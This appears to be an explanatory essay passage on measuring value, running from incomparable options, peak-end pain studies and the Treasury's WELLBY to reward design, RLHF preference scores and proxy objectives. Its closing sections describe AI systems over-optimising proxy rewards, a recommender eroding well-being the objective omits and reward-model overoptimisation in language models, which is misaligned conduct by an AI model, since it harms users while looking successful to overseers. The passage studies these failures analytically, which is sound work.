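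Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness rules out salaries at which accounting is definitely not better and skydiving is definitely not better either. A range of such salaries would presumably have a blurred upper edge, where it is false that skydiving is better but neither true nor false that accounting is. Accounting would then have the stronger claim to be the better career, and Broome thought that this would be enough to make it better, so the edge couldn't be blurred. Since blurred edges are hard to avoid, he concluded that it is vague throughout the range which career is better.

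Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and argues separately that hard choices are not cases of it. If two people disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can settle the matter by tossing a coin. If the woman choosing between careers tossed a coin to decide which counts as better, she would still wonder whether it was. This describes hard choices accurately, but the difference may only be that more depends on how we apply the word "better" than on how we apply "bald".

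### Sets of utility functions

Whichever explanation is right, no single utility function can represent a ranking with this gap. Let A be accounting, A+ accounting with the raise, and S skydiving. Neither career is better, so u(A) must equal u(S). The raise is an improvement, so u(A+) > u(A), and therefore u(A+) > u(S). This ranks accounting with the raise above skydiving, which contradicts step 3.

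Using a set of utility functions, as in Aumann's theory, avoids the contradiction. One option then counts as at least as good as another only if every function assigns it at least as high a number.

Every transitive ranking has a set like this, however many pairs of options it leaves unranked. For each option x, let the function uₓ assign 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to the others. Suppose y is at least as good as z. If z is at least as good as some option x, then by transitivity y is too, so no function assigns y a lower number than z. Now suppose instead that y is not at least as good as z. Then the function for z assigns 1 to z and 0 to y. So y is at least as good as z exactly when every function assigns y a number at least as high as z's.

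These functions rank only outcomes that are known with certainty. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the corresponding result for lotteries, showing that a set of expected-utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition.

Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't represent parity by giving each option a range of values and calling one option better when its whole range is higher. One difficulty arises when a small raise would improve either career, accounting or skydiving, without making it better than the other. Each career's range with the raise must be wholly above its range without it. If accounting's original range reaches at least as high as skydiving's, accounting with the raise is wholly above skydiving. If skydiving's original range reaches higher, skydiving with the raise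 is wholly above accounting. So the method wrongly implies that the raise would make at least one of the careers better than the other.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

Suppose the woman cares about security and adventure, and thinks security deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. Each weight in that range gives her one utility function. The table adds a job as an outdoor instructor and shows the utility functions for security weights of 40% and 60%.

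| Option | Security | Adventure | Score with 40% on security | Score with 60% on security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Accounting with the raise | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Skydiving | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Outdoor instructor | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The raise improves accounting under every weight, but whether accounting is then better than skydiving depends on the weight. No option is now at least as good as all the others, so she can't choose by that rule, though several weaker rules remain.

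The most permissive rule allows any option that no other option beats. It excludes only accounting without the raise. A stricter rule allows only options that are best under at least one weight. This also excludes the instructor's job, because for every weight from 40% to 60%, one of the other two careers scores more than 5.

A cautious person might choose the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 4.6 for accounting with the raise, 4.4 for skydiving and 4.7 for the instructor's job, so she would become an instructor, which the stricter rule forbids. This method also requires scores from different functions to be in the same units. If we multiply the last column by ten, each function still gives the same ranking, but skydiving now has the highest worst score, 5.6. Comparing scores within one person therefore raises the same problem as adding Ann's utility to Bob's.

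She could also keep whatever she has unless every function favours a change, so her choice depends on where she starts. If she can't rank a mug against any sum between $3 and $7, under this rule she will pay no more than about $3 to get one and demand about $7 to give it up. Incomplete rankings are therefore one possible explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices.

Public bodies sometimes narrow the options without choosing among them. Wang, writing mainly about how machines could handle such choices, describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and how far the organs travelled. They could then rule out any policy if another did better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest, and they left policymakers to choose among those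 that remained. But a policy can survive this test and still be clearly worse than another. If one policy prevents a thousand more deaths but moves each liver a mile further, neither rules out the other, though few people would find the choice hard.

### The case for one scale

Value monists think that all goods can go on one scale, and they point out that people constantly trade off values they call sacred. A parent who drives a child to a birthday party accepts a small risk to the child's life for an afternoon's fun. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people's choices may contradict their claims to give a value infinite weight. This is a strong argument against infinite weights, but a much weaker one against the view that some goods can't be ranked against each other, because a person may choose to become an accountant and still deny that it was the better career.

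Monists can add that the common scale need not be money. A utilitarian can agree with Elizabeth Anderson that towns shouldn't sell medals for bravery and that friends shouldn't charge for their company, because people's lives go worse without honour and friendship. Most objections to pricing are therefore objections to economic valuation, and a utilitarian can count the losses they describe.

Sandel and Anderson go further. Sandel says the objection from corruption would condemn prostitution even when the prostitute is wealthy, likes the work and freely chooses it. If the arrangement makes nobody's life worse, a utilitarian has no reason to object to it. Anderson argues that we value people first, and care about outcomes because we care about people. She therefore rejects the idea that acting well means producing the best outcome. But caring about people doesn't tell us whom to help. A doctor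 with one dose and two patients may care about both, and still has to decide whose need is greater.

Leaving options unranked can also make a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose the woman has the accounting job with the raise. She doesn't think it better than skydiving, so she may swap. She doesn't think skydiving better than accounting without the raise, so she may swap again, and she has now lost $500 a year. Her preferences allow these swaps but, unlike those of someone caught in a money pump, don't require them. She can avoid the loss by refusing any job that is worse than one she has already given up. But then whether she may swap skydiving for accounting without the raise depends on which jobs she has had, even if her past doesn't change her prospects in either career.

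Governments can make a similar mistake. Suppose one safety programme spends $20 million for each death it prevents and another spends $1 million. Moving $20 million from the first programme to the second would lose one life and save twenty. If the government refuses to compare the programmes out of respect for life, nineteen more people die. This is a powerful argument for comparing lives with lives, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on safety and how much on theatres, where a gap in the ranking is more plausible.

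Goods that cannot be ranked cause more trouble for utilitarianism than for markets. Prices rank any two goods on the market, whether or not anyone can say which is better. But a utilitarian needs to know how good each person's life is. If a woman's life as an accountant and her life as a skydiver cannot be measured on one scale, the utilitarian has no single number to add to everyone else's. Counting only pleasure might not help, because she may be unable to rank years of calm contentment against moments of exhilaration. Bentham had similar trouble equating intense pleasures with long ones.

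As with imprecise weights for different people, a utilitarian can still settle some cases. Suppose losing a limb is at least as bad as 5,000 colds and at most as bad as 50,000. If the clinic can use its dose either to save a limb or to cure 1,000 colds, it should save the limb. If the dose could cure 100,000 colds instead, the clinic should cure them. With 10,000 colds, saving the limb does more good at some values in that range and curing the colds does more at others, so the clinic can't decide just by aiming to produce the most good.

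## Measuring happiness directly, 1990s to the present

A clinic that can't work out how many colds are as bad as a lost limb could ask patients how they feel. Most economists had stopped using such reports after Robbins, and Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* dates the revival of interest to the 1970s. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues returned to Bentham's quantity, the pleasure or pain of a moment, and recorded it as people felt it.

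### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

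Their basic measurement is instant utility, how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is. They compare it to feeling hot or cold. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling. If pleasure works this way, it has the true zero that Edgeworth's hedonimeter needed.

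Edgeworth took the total pleasure in an experience to be the area under its curve. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to assume to get this result:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total.
- Making a moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total always raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical conditions, these assumptions hold exactly when experiences rank by

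∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0.

This can be shown by dividing an hour into equal slices. Under the third assumption, the ranking of what could happen in one slice doesn't depend on the others, so the total is a sum with one term for each slice. Under the first, a minute of pain is equally bad before or after a neutral minute, so every slice has the same function v. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes an area.

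The readings only need to be in the right order and have a fixed zero, because v converts them into amounts that can be added over time. If two minutes of pain at level 4 are exactly as bad as one minute at level 7, then v(7) is twice v(4), but someone has to judge that the two are equally bad. A stronger assumption is that adding the same amount to the readings of two experiences for the same length of time never changes which is worse. Equal differences in the readings then represent equal differences in value, and we can use the area under the original curve.

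The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis, so the value of an afternoon seems to depend on the morning. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tiredness will lower the afternoon's readings. This deals with tiredness, but not with the objection that a life that goes from misery to joy is better than one with the same moments in reverse. Their theory gives both lives the same total, because it counts only the time spent at each level. *Back to Kahneman* adds that it may be hard to find real episodes that are independent of other episodes and whose readings capture everything relevant.

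Kahneman and colleagues claim less than Bentham did. Their theory applies where someone has already judged that experience is a relevant standard. A short, painful medical procedure is a good candidate for that standard. They don't assume that experience covers everything people care about.

### Pain endured and pain remembered

People remember pain by its worst and last moments rather than by its sum over time. In a 1996 study at a Toronto hospital, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and rated the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a good deal, but the correlation between duration and remembered pain was only 0.03. The correlation between remembered pain and the average of the worst moment and the last moments was 0.67. Kahneman and colleagues call this pattern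 the peak-end rule.

It follows that adding mild pain to the end of a painful experience can improve the memory of it. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant. Half did the longer trial first. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

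For 21 of the 32 participants, pain fell noticeably during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If it peaked at 8.5 and fell steadily, the peak-end average was 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. But the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute at an average of 6.45, or about 3.2 point-minutes. Seventeen of the 21 chose to repeat the long trial. Most participants could say which trial was longer, so they had noticed the extra time.

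Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less painful than the earlier part of the procedure.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
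| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the extended procedure remembered less discomfort. The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance, though it became statistically significant once Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, the reasons for the procedure and its findings.

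This trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 99 point-minutes for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one. The two groups endured about the same total pain because small differences earlier in the procedure offset the extra time. Average pain also correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, better than either the peak (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) alone. The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but patients' memories depended on more than the peak and the end.

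Still, the choice of quantity matters. Suppose a doctor can remove the instrument now or leave it in for another minute at a pain of 1.7. She should remove it now to minimise the pain of the procedure, but leave it in to minimise the pain the patient remembers. A follower of Bentham might also leave it in, because a patient who remembers less pain may come back for screening and avoid a painful cancer. But that reason depends on later experiences, so it no longer applies if the patient will never need another colonoscopy or think about this one again. Someone who wants to improve the memory itself would still leave the instrument in.

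I find it hard to see why the memory should win in that case. When people in related experiments compared descriptions of a short painful trial and the same trial with extra pain, they almost always chose the short one. They went wrong when they judged the episodes one at a time.

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that a common argument for respecting people's choices, that people know what is good for them, is weaker than economists assume. They aren't defending paternalism, and see the value of freedom and the danger of coercive power as better reasons to leave people alone. But their conclusion is a problem for anyone who infers well-being from what people choose or pay.

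### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

Recording every moment of everyone's life is impractical, so governments ask people to rate their lives overall. Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The answer is a judgement about a life, so it is closer to remembered utility than to a sum of moments. The man with the toasters could therefore give the same answer with or without his daily shock.

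A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point on this scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The 2026 Green Book keeps the unit and refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. When an MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance, she announced no new figure, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

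The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the £70,158 value of a year in full health. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is no better than death, so a healthy year is worth seven points, at £10,023 each. The choice of 1 is partly a guess, and a small British study put that level at about 2, which would make each point worth £11,693.

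The higher estimate comes from the relation between income and life satisfaction. If satisfaction rises by β times the natural logarithm of income, a small gain is worth income ÷ β per point. The study behind the estimate used a scale from 1 to 7 and found β = 1.25. The Treasury multiplied this by 11/7, because the newer scale has eleven possible answers instead of seven, and got 1.96. Average earnings of £30,673 divided by 1.96 give £15,649. (Multiplying by 10/6, the ratio of the distances between the lowest and highest answers, would have given about £14,700.)

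Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, so the guidance prices a year of unemployment at £5,980, on top of the lost wages. The price per point is the same for rich and poor, which can reverse the ranking given by unweighted willingness to pay. Suppose a council can spend £2 million on a noise barrier beside one of two roads. A thousand people live near each road, the benefit lasts one year, and everyone would pay what the income formula implies.

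| | North Road | South Road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per person | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| Gain in life satisfaction per person | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total willingness to pay | £3.06 million | £1.53 million |
| WELLBYs gained | 100 | 200 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £1.3 million | £2.6 million |

The council should build only the North Road barrier if it measures benefits by willingness to pay, and only the South Road barrier if it measures them in WELLBYs, because in each case the other barrier isn't worth its cost.

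A flat price per point has the same effect as weighting each person's payment by average income divided by her own, which is the distributional weight for an exponent of 1. But the Treasury uses an exponent of 1.3 when it adjusts the £13,000 for later growth in income per head, the same inconsistency as in its other guidance.

The two measures could disagree even if everyone were equally rich. The amount residents would pay for quiet depends on how much they expect to enjoy it, and people are often poor at predicting this. In experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants couldn't predict how their own liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it. Life-satisfaction studies avoid this problem by comparing people who already have quiet with people who don't, but the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their satisfaction.

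### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published an analysis of more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans. People's evaluations of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income. Their feelings on the previous day, which the survey measured with yes-or-no questions, stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year.

In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found instead that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $75,000. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale.

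Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on their disagreement with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published a joint paper in 2023. In Killingsworth's data, happiness did level off at about $100,000, but only among the least happy people. For happier people it kept rising, and for the happiest group it rose faster. They attributed the 2010 plateau to the survey's questions, which mainly measured unhappiness. Most people say yes when asked if they were happy yesterday, so the answers couldn't distinguish the happy from the very happy. These correlations don't show how much happier a given person would become with a higher income.

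If the logarithmic relation holds for each individual, there is no fixed exchange rate between money and happiness, even for one person. On the Treasury's figures, someone earning £30,673 would pay up to about £19,600 a year to gain two points of life satisfaction, but would need about £54,400 to accept losing two. The flat price values both changes at £26,000. The Treasury accepts this inaccuracy to keep the rule simple, and suggests an additional calculation when a policy changes someone's satisfaction by more than about half a point.

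The logarithmic curve also depends on treating the steps of the scale as equal. Suppose a person's answer is r = a + 1.96 ln(income). If we relabel each answer r as e^(r/1.96), the new labels are proportional to income, and each extra pound adds the same amount however rich the person is. The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the ranking alone can't show diminishing marginal utility here either. But on the new labels, going from 8 to 9 is about 21 times as large a change as going from 2 to 3. People may use the scale that way, but hardly anyone would guess that they do.

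### Bond and Lang's relabelling

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) applied this kind of argument to comparisons between groups. Many surveys offer only three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and as Bond told Purdue University (2019), people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are.

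Suppose people in two towns give the following answers, and that happiness in each town follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If we set the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" at 0, and the one between "pretty happy" and "very happy" at 1, the share of people giving each answer determines the town's average and spread. Northtown has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 1, while Southtown has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 1.5.

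| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if normal | Average if log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northtown | 27.4% | 38.1% | 34.5% | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Southtown | 39.5% | 26.1% | 34.5% | 0.4 | 4.6 |

Northtown looks happier if happiness follows a bell curve. But the same answers fit equally well if the logarithm of happiness follows the bell curve, which makes happiness itself log-normal. Average happiness is then e^(m + s²/2), where m and s are the average and spread of the bell curve, and Southtown has the higher average. Because Southtown's spread is greater, a few of its very happy people are now enormously happy, which raises its average.

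Such reversals are impossible only if one group has a larger share of people above every level of happiness. Bond and Lang argue that in large samples the estimated distributions almost always cross somewhere, so some relabelling will reverse the ranking. In an appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, they retested nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer ones but countries don't become happier as they grow richer. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

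The proof is sound, but it allows any relabelling that keeps the order. In the two towns, the reversal depends entirely on people in the top category, and the survey shows only that they are above the boundary. On the log-normal scale, that boundary is at 2.7, and a Southtown resident two spreads above the middle is at 30. Statistics can't rule out that someone is eleven times as happy as a person who only just counts as very happy, but whether anyone is remains a question about psychology.

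One reply is to compare medians. Relabelling the scale never changes which person is in the middle, so Northtown has the happier median resident on both scales. This works for a researcher who wants to know which town's typical resident is happier. It doesn't help a utilitarian, because total happiness is higher if the happiest tenth are ecstatic rather than content, even though the median is the same.

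Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed in 2023 to use response times to detect differences in happiness among people who give the same answer. A person far above the boundary for "very happy" should choose that answer faster than a person just above it. They confirmed this in an online experiment and used the times to test the usual assumptions about how happiness is distributed. The assumptions failed in some cases, but on the whole the conventional results held up. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people's numerical ratings predict whether they will later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relation is roughly linear. This would be surprising if some steps on the scale were twenty times as large as others. But the tendency to leave may not rise in proportion to unhappiness, so a linear relation is only indirect evidence of equal steps.

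### Whether people use the numbers alike

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's steps may be larger than another's. Suppose Ann uses the whole scale from 0 to 10, while Bob never goes below 4 or above 7. An improvement that takes both from the worst life they can imagine to the best adds ten points for Ann and three for Bob. Measured in WELLBYs, helping Ann is worth more than three times as much. Ann may feel more, or she may just use a wider range of numbers. Edgeworth had the same problem with people who notice finer differences.

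*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019) tested the assumption that everyone turns happiness into answers by the same rule, and consistently rejected it. In 2023 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues used calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone, so any differences in the answers reflect how people use the scale. They found substantial differences, some related to age, sex and other characteristics. Correcting for them changed some results about well-being but not others. This approach seems the most promising, though it assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for neutral questions as for rating their own life.

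Kahneman and colleagues were more optimistic, at least about pain. For 53 of the patients in the 1996 colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the discomfort each minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients later reported. The physicians' own ratings correlated with the patients' at 0.67. So an onlooker can often tell which of two patients is in more pain. But the correlation would be just as high if every patient's numbers were twice as large, so it doesn't show that a point means the same amount of pain for everyone. Life satisfaction is also much harder to observe than pain.

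Answers to direct questions therefore give a reasonably good ordering of one person's better and worse times, and a rough ordering across people. To add up WELLBYs, the Treasury must also assume that the answers form an interval scale, with steps of the same size for everyone. Some evidence suggests that this assumption is approximately right for groups, but good evidence suggests that it is wrong for many individuals. Bond thinks the wish for one number is a mistake. He told Medical Xpress (2019) that a single summary score is "a really seductive thing", and Lang suggested tracking suicide, illness and length of life instead. Those measures would avoid the scale, but the council couldn't use them to decide where to put its noise barrier.

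For that decision, an approximate scale may be enough. South Road gains 200 points and North Road gains 100, so South Road has the larger gain in happiness unless a point represents at least twice as much happiness on North Road. If the gains were 105 and 100, a small difference in how the two groups use the scale could reverse the ranking.

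## Writing one objective for a learning system

If a council's total favours the wrong noise barrier, someone at the meeting can object. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train a program to pursue a goal, gives people less opportunity to object. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Anything its designers care about must affect the reward to influence what the program learns.

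### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that all our goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. This reward hypothesis is broader than utilitarianism because it covers bad goals as well as good ones. It also assumes less, because the reward only has to rank behaviour in the order the goal requires and doesn't have to measure pleasure or anything else.

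*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals meet this requirement. It treats a goal as a preference ranking over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between them. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, which a program with limited memory can't store. Designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

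For a Markov reward to exist, the ranking must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Let t be one step and h the history that follows it. The five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function, which gives each lottery its expected value, such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, discounts what comes after. If one future is better than another by 10 and the discount is 0.9, it is better by 9 once the step comes first. A first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had derived a similar formula from a condition they call memorylessness, which requires that someone comparing two futures can ignore how she reached the present. Their version also allows multipliers above 1.

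Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should give a patient one dose a day, in the morning or evening. Two doses are dangerous, and with none he goes untreated. Let the rewards be *a* for a morning dose, *b* for no morning dose, *c* for an evening dose and *d* for no evening dose. Without discounting, the two good days earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, while the two bad days earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. The good days together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the bad days, so the good days can't each earn more than both bad days. Discounting doesn't help, because *c* would have to be greater than *d* to make an evening dose better after an untreated morning, and less than *d* to make it worse after a treated one. Bowling and colleagues discuss the same kind of goal, in which a designer wants opposite actions in two states.

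The designer can fix this by making the reward also depend on a record of today's doses. The same fix works for other goals that involve the past. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward can't easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the description of the present includes the promise.

Violations of the other axioms are harder to repair. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) stress that a designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Completeness rules out goals that treat some values, such as happiness and justice, as incomparable. Independence rules out many risk-sensitive goals, including the common preferences in Allais's gambles.

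A penalty for variance is another form of sensitivity to risk. Suppose a program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts three times the variance from the mean scores the first policy 0.75 and the second 1. But if the reward for the second choice doesn't depend on the first result, it can't favour adding 1 after a 0 and adding 0 after a 1.

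Abel and colleagues admit that "dogma" is too harsh a word for the reward hypothesis. Sutton offered the hypothesis to organise people's thinking about goals, and it led to many of the field's best-known algorithms. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what they give up by using a reward, and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical conditions.

### A score from pairs of choices

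Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a good conversation. Chatbot developers therefore estimate one from people's choices, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a preference model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores.

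The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so A scores ln 3, or 1.10, more than B, and B scores ln 4, or 1.39, more than C. If C scores 0, B scores 1.39 and A scores 2.48. The formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C at odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. If they prefer A only 60% of the time, no three scores can match all three percentages, and the fitted scores are a compromise.

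We can add 100 to all three scores without changing any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so we can also add 100 to the scores for one prompt without changing the scores for another. We therefore can't learn from their choices whether a good answer to a medical question is worth more than a good answer to a crossword clue.

Like Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, the unit of the score reflects how reliably people tell two things apart, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one. The two scores then differ by ln 99, or 4.6. If, for another prompt, 60% prefer a response advising a man with chest pain to go to hospital over one advising him to rest, the scores differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The spelling mistake makes about eleven times as much difference to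 the score, although the bad medical advice could kill someone.

### Two groups, one score

When raters disagree, a single score has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the preference model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most students only slightly but badly hurts the few who need the grant.

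The table gives numbers for a version of this example in which four-fifths of the students have high incomes and the company has them compare every pair of responses equally often.

| Response | Value to a high-income student | Value to a low-income student | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay advice | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Tips for campus visits | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 40% |
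| Pell Grant information | 1 | 30 | 6.8 | 20% |

The grant information has the highest average value but wins the fewest comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the last column. That column is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking.

If a response wins more often than the formula predicts, raising its score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins in total. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it also has more predicted wins in total. Ranking responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

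If the grant information were worth 3 to a low-income student instead of 30, its average value would fall from 6.8 to 1.4, the lowest of the three. But every student would still make the same choices, so the company would have the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited comparisons. Anyone who had only the rankings of the two patients at the clinic faced the same difficulty.

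Borda scores don't always follow the majority either. In the earlier example with five voters, y scored more points than x, although x beat every other option three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that training chatbots from human feedback can likewise pass over a response that would beat every other one head to head.

The scores rank responses by average value if raters disagree only because of random errors that are alike for every response. A tired rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button does little harm. But the ranking can be wrong when groups of raters have systematically different preferences.

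A company could try to weight choices by how strongly people feel about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. For example, a few users might care enormously about getting instructions for hurting someone. Raters could also exaggerate how strongly they feel. The Borda count already gives them some reason to misreport, because a rater can help her favourite response by ranking its closest rival last.

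Data other than pairwise comparisons can reveal more about who disagrees with whom. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences among three options are necessary. These may help a company find the low-income students in its data. But those students would rank the three responses the same way whether the grant information is worth 3 to them or 30, so the ranking can't show how much they need it.

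### Measurable stand-ins

A company that runs a recommendation system can maximise a number that is even easier to collect, since it can count clicks and revenue automatically. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when such a number omits something people value. They imagine a system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, variety and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and interaction quality in the system's objective.

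In their example, true value is the sum of all four amounts. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. The table starts from an invented position in which variety and well-being are high.

| Revenue and interactions (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | System's score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
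| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, so a company checking its results would have good reason to continue. From the third row on, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually below where it started.

If the system settles, every quantity its objective omits must be at its minimum. Suppose the objective counts revenue and omits well-being. As long as well-being is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by reducing well-being slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue.

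In this example, the loss is limited because variety and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result for cases where moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In these cases, a system that maximises its score will end up at or below any given level of true value, however low, provided something the score omits can fall far enough.

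This happens when each extra unit of revenue adds less value or uses more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell divide the value of a little more of something by the resources it uses, much as the shopper compared marginal utility per dollar. The four ratios are equal in the table's third row, where true value is highest.

The theorem describes the end point of optimisation but doesn't show when harm begins. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this turning point for language models. They used one large preference model in place of human raters, trained smaller preference models on its choices, and then optimised responses against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score was only a stand-in for true quality, but the experiment found the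 pattern in the table without assuming that anyone had left out an attribute.

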